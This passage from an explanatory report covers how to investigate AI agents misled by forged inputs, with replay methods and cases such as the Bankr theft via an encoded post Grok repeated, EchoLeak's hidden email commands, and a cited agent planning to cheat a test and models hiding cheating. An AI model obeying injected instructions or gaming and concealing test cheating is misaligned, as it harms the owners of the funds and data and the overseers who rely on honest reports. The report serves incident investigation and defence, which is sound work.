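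Ezell and colleagues list injected instructions and misleading web pages as separate problems with the agent's information. They also classify drawing a conclusion from misleading information as a cognitive error, which fits poorly when the agent was given false facts. An agent that follows its owner's instructions and sells because of a forged report of an arrest has made this error by their definition. If the investigator records only the agent's error, the company may change the model when it needed to add a second news source.

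### Five steps and the records they need

| Step | Records |
|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Prompts, tool calls and outputs, the model's written reasoning, filter decisions, memory and ledger, all with times |
| Recover what the agent received | The complete prompt for the decision, as the surrounding code assembled it |
| Trace each input to its origin | Message headers, saved copies of web pages, tool versions, entries at the source of record |
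| Replay the decision | Exact model version and settings, saved tool outputs, a working copy of the surrounding code |
| Find the check that was absent or failed | Change logs, the rules in force that day, the authorization layer's decisions |

The operator should first block the agent's access to money, then copy its records before restarting anything, because a restart can erase the conversation. The copy should be stored where the agent has no write access, since a forger who can edit the agent's memory might also edit a log stored in the same place.

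Records may also be deleted before anyone investigates. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. A lender that discovers a forged payslip months later, when the borrower stops paying, would find those records gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage for agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases. An operator can also keep its own copies, because its software sends the prompts and receives the answers.

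Investigators need copies of the text that the model received, which can differ from what a person sees in the original file, as it did with Snyk's doctored financial statement. If several agents share a decision, investigators need each agent's prompt, because a trading agent that read only an aggregator's summary never received the false headline itself.

An agent's log shows what a tool returned, but not whether it was true. To find out, an investigator must compare a suspicious price with another vendor's record for the same minute, or a suspicious ledger with the broker's statement. The evidence can also be outside the operator's records. In the Emulex hoax, investigators had to trace a headline to a press release, and the release to an email that only Internet Wire held.

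An investigator looking for the failed check should not assume that a control worked just because it existed. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit that its order software never used. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers log changes to the model and its surrounding code, because the log can show whether a recent update caused the problem.

Software may eventually do some of the reconstruction. *AIR* (2026) tests a system that detects an incident, contains it and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. The tests cover agents that write code, act in a physical setting or operate a computer. The evaluation omits the repair score for irreversible incidents, which would include a completed cryptocurrency transfer.

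### Twenty replays of one payment

In an invented example, a company's agent is allowed to pay a new bank account only after the finance department has checked it. The agent pays $8,400 to a new account listed on a supplier's invoice. Its inbox also contained a note claiming that finance had approved the account, but finance denies this. The investigator restores the saved prompt and reruns the decision with a dummy payment tool.

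| Version of the inputs (illustrative) | Runs that paid |
|---|---|
| Everything the agent received | 9 of 10 |
| Forged note removed | 0 of 10 |
| Forged note replaced by an unrelated message from the same sender | 0 of 10 |
| Forged note kept, real status ("not checked") added | 1 of 10 |

The first two versions contain the main result. If the note made no difference, and nine of those 20 runs paid for some other reason, the chance that all nine would be among the ten with the note is

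$$\frac{\binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{0}}{\binom{20}{9}}=\frac{10}{167{,}960}$$

or about one in 17,000. The exact rates are much less certain. Nine out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to nearly 100%, and zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%.

The test with the unrelated message rules out the possibility that adding any text at all would have changed the decision, which Wang and Saxena's fake-news tests could not do. The last version tests a repair by giving the model the true status. This helps a lot, but one payment still goes through, so the company should have code block the payment until finance's own system contains an approval.

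A single replay of each version could easily mislead. The agent declines to pay in about one in ten runs with the note, and an investigator who saw only one of those runs would conclude that the note was harmless. If an agent instead paid half the time whatever its inbox contained, one run with the note and one without would produce a payment only in the run with the note in 25% of investigations, and the investigator would wrongly blame the note. With ten runs of each version, such an agent would pay in nine or more runs with the note and in none without it only about once in 95,000 investigations.

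Some agents would sometimes have made the bad payment anyway. If $p_1$ is the rate with the false item and $p_0$ the rate without it, the share of bad payments that the item accounts for is

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

provided that the item never prevents a payment the agent would otherwise have made. At 90% and 0%, the note accounts for all of them. If the agent had also paid in three of ten runs without the note, the share would be two-thirds, and the company would have another fault to find.

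Repeating one prompt is appropriate here, unlike in the fake-news benchmark, because the question concerns only that prompt. The investigator should keep the randomness setting the agent used in operation.

The replay must also begin no later than the point where the agent first read the false item. If the agent read the item on Monday, saved a summary of it and made the payment on Thursday, removing the item from Thursday's prompt leaves the summary in place. The investigator has to remove the item from Monday's input and run the whole sequence again, using the tool outputs saved on each day. If the altered run calls a tool that the original never called, the investigator has no saved output to use and has to invent one.

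Some incidents are hard to replay because the model has changed. If the developer has retired the original version, a replay on its successor tests a different agent. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to give the model's exact version and, if they are not sensitive, settings such as the temperature and random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). For severe cases, they propose that developers give investigators secure access to the original model and its surrounding code.

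### The agent's own explanation

Asking an agent why it made a payment is quicker than replaying the incident, but the answer is weak evidence. The language model cannot look up the calculation that produced the payment, so it writes a new explanation from whatever is in its prompt. Asking whether a particular note persuaded it also suggests an answer.

Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is more useful, and Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep it. In one case they cite, an OpenAI agent had written out its plan to cheat a test by skipping some of the checks. But they warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. In an experiment they cite, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always listed first. The models then favoured the first option, but their explanations almost never mentioned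 the pattern. Training can also make written reasoning less reliable. When developers penalised models for writing about cheating, the models sometimes learned to hide it.

The deceived agents in ScamWorld mostly gave the user's request as their reason, but the request could not fully explain what they did. An investigator can still use an agent's stated reason to choose which input to remove first in a replay, and then trust the replay's result.

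Without logs, even the type of failure can remain unknown. EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, let a malicious email with hidden commands extract confidential data. Ezell and colleagues found that the public notices did not show whether Copilot had mistaken the commands for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway, two failures that might need different fixes.

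### Two thefts at Bankr

Bankr is a cryptocurrency trading tool with an AI agent that takes orders in ordinary language, such as to swap or send tokens. The agent answers on X as @bankrbot, and Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. Bankr had two thefts in May 2026, and some reports confused them.

The 4 May theft involved Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had a Bankr wallet because it posts on X. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, an attacker posted an encoded message, which Grok decoded and repeated in a public reply as an order to Bankr's agent. The agent treated the reply as coming from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to a stranger. Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet. Grok's wallet also held a membership token that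 gave it wider transfer rights.

The post was an injected instruction to Grok, but Bankr's agent received an order that really did come from Grok's account. Checking the sender would not have exposed the problem, just as checking the AP's account would not have exposed the 2013 hoax. The mistake was to treat anything Grok's account published as the account owner's decision, because a chatbot that answers strangers will publish text they have shaped.

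The records also show which check failed. To prevent this kind of attack, Bankr had once blocked its agent from processing Grok's replies, but the newest version of the agent lacked the block. Bankr restored it after the theft and advised people who run agent wallets to turn off orders through X replies and restrict their access keys. An investigator with Bankr's change log could have found the missing block without knowing anything about Grok.

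On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets. It stopped all transactions and promised to repay the losses, whereas the retail brokers' terms leave an agent's losses with the customer.

| | 4 May | 19 May |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets | One, linked to Grok | 14 |
| Taken | 3 billion DRB tokens | Ether and other holdings |
| Reported value | $150,000 to $200,000 | $150,000 or at least $170,000; no confirmed total |
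| Recovery | Attacker's side had returned 80%, according to 0xDeployer | Bankr promised full repayment |
| Cause | Order repeated by Grok | Not established |

The 4 May incident and the 14-wallet theft are two events with different dates, wallets and assets, and Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* (2026) lists them separately. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026), which gives the estimate of at least $170,000, attributes the 14-wallet theft to encoded messages, but that detail appears to come from the 4 May incident.

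The cause of the second theft is much less clear than in the headlines. In a post reproduced by The Merkle, Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain-security company SlowMist, attributed the explanation to @bankrbot's own reply, which called the theft a "social engineering exploit targeting the trust layer between automated agents". He added only that the theft seemed to be aimed at Grok and Bankr's agent. Several outlets, however, reported that he had traced it to the connection between the two.

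Bankr publishes company announcements from the same account that its agent uses to answer customers. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* describes the agent telling one customer that their balances were already zero. The agent may therefore have generated the reply that Yu Xian quoted about its own failure, perhaps drawing on public posts about 4 May. Either way, the outlets that repeated the explanation add no independent support, because they all relied on Yu Xian's post.

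Some evidence fits another cause, the theft of private keys, which are the codes that authorize transactions. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that Austen Allred, an entrepreneur whose wallet lost its Ether, found no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account, and takes this as a hint that the attacker had obtained the keys some other way. Bankr told victims to create new wallets on clean devices and look for malware, which is the usual advice after keys are stolen but could also have been a precaution. Bankr had also restored the block on Grok's replies after the first theft, so the same route should have been closed by 19 May.

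Comparing Bankr's log with the public blockchain, which records every transfer from the 14 wallets, could test these explanations. If orders in a chat had caused the transfers, the log would contain a matching request for each. If someone had used stolen keys outside Bankr's system, the blockchain would contain transfers that are missing from the log. Until someone makes that comparison, both explanations are speculation. SlowMist found about $440,000 in three addresses linked to the attacker, but this does not measure the loss either, since the addresses may contain money from elsewhere.

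### A correct balance, misread

Nobody reported a forged input in the Lobstar Wilde transfer of February 2026. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the bot to trade $50,000 of cryptocurrency into $1 million, and strangers had created a token in its honour and given it 5% of the supply. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the bot often sent small amounts of this token to people who asked for help. When a user asked for a sum worth a little over $300, saying that his uncle needed treatment for tetanus, the bot sent him all of its roughly 53 million tokens.

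According to Pash, the bot's session had crashed because the name of a tool exceeded a length limit. In the new session the bot still had its files and long-term notes, but it had lost the earlier conversation and with it the knowledge that it already owned millions of tokens. It bought a small amount to give away, looked up its balance and assumed that everything there was the new purchase. The correct amount was

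$$\text{tokens bought}=\text{balance after}-\text{balance before}$$

and the bot behaved as though the balance before had been zero. At the price implied by SolanaFloor's valuation of $441,000, the requested sum was about 37,000 tokens, so the bot sent about 1,400 times too many. The recipient sold them for only about $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers, and Finder's account gives yet another value, about $250,000.

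The bot read an accurate balance, whereas the agent in TradeTrap's false holdings case received a wrong number and acted on it consistently. An investigator can tell these cases apart by comparing each input with its source of record. If an input is false, the next step is to find out who changed it and whether they did so deliberately. If every input is true, the fault lies in the agent or its surrounding code.

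One input in this case may have been false, because nobody has confirmed the story about the uncle. A lie there could explain why the bot gave him anything, but not why it gave him everything. Replays could separate the two effects:

| Proposed replay | Expected result if Pash is right |
|---|---|
| Tetanus story, earlier balance unknown | Bot sends everything |
| Tetanus story, earlier balance restored | Bot sends about $300 |
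| Different request that also earns a tip, earlier balance unknown | Bot sends everything |

The explanation comes from Pash, the developer, and some traders suspected a publicity stunt, especially after the token rose sharply. The saved files, the crash report and the purchase order would show whether the sequence he described took place. Some of the evidence is gone because the conversation lost in the crash can't be replayed.

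### Entries in public databases

People who want to know how often such incidents happen will probably turn to a public database. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that collects cases from news reports. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The monitor's entries for Bankr and Lobstar Wilde have AI-generated summaries.

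OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) correctly classifies the 4 May theft as prompt injection and gives the number of tokens and their approximate value. Its summary attributes the theft to weak wallet permissions and prompt controls, but does not mention the block that Bankr had dropped. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the Lobstar Wilde loss to a misinterpreted request for a donation. According to Pash, the bot understood the request but lost track of its own tokens. A researcher who counted causes from the summaries would therefore misclassify the Lobstar Wilde loss.

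The entries have the same limits as the news reports behind them. Ezell and colleagues found that the OECD monitor and similar databases lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. They cite work on two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A broad classification could give both the same harm and the same technical cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites work that uses language models to infer causes from incident reports. If a report has mixed up two thefts, as happened with Bankr, the inference will repeat the error.

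These databases probably underrepresent false facts because they leave little trace of a malfunction. A lender whose agent accepts a forged payslip may record only an unpaid loan, and an investor whose agent sells on a false rumour may see only a bad trade. Neither case reaches a newspaper, while a public theft by injected instruction is much easier to notice. Entry counts are therefore a poor guide to which kind is more common, and attacks that a safeguard stopped are likely to be missing too.

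An incident report would be far more useful for reconstruction if it included a copy or digital fingerprint of the suspect input, the result of checking that input against the source of record, and how often the agent repeated the action in replays with and without it. Ezell and colleagues already recommend that incident reports include the exact model version, the tools involved and logs with sensitive details removed. The forged text may contain a customer's details or a working attack, so a public version might have to omit it.

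### Duties to report

When reporting is voluntary, companies decide whether to publish what they find. They have the necessary logs but, as Ezell and colleagues note, little incentive to publish. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the code of practice for these providers also asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, as far as the provider can reconstruct them. Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not said how to do this analysis or what records to use.

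This duty falls on the model's provider, but a false input often enters somewhere else. In the 4 May theft, xAI would have had Grok's prompt and reasoning, while Bankr had the code that turned a reply into a transfer. Neither company could have replayed the whole sequence alone. A report from xAI would have covered the decoded message but not the dropped block.

Under older rules, US banks must generally report suspected crimes involving $5,000 or more to the Treasury's financial-crime unit and keep the supporting documents for five years. A bank that treated the agent's prompt, its tool calls and the forged document as supporting documents would preserve most of what is needed to replay the incident, and for much longer than 30 days. But these reports are confidential, so other banks and researchers can't learn from them directly, and the rules don't require banks to determine whether the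 agent would have acted differently without the false input.

Regulators can demand logs that a public database will never receive. Ezell and colleagues doubt that regulators always have the technical expertise to analyse these logs, and they found no secure, standard channel for companies to share such sensitive data. They suggest that regulators publish parts of the incident data or regular reports on trends, so that outsiders can also judge the investigations.
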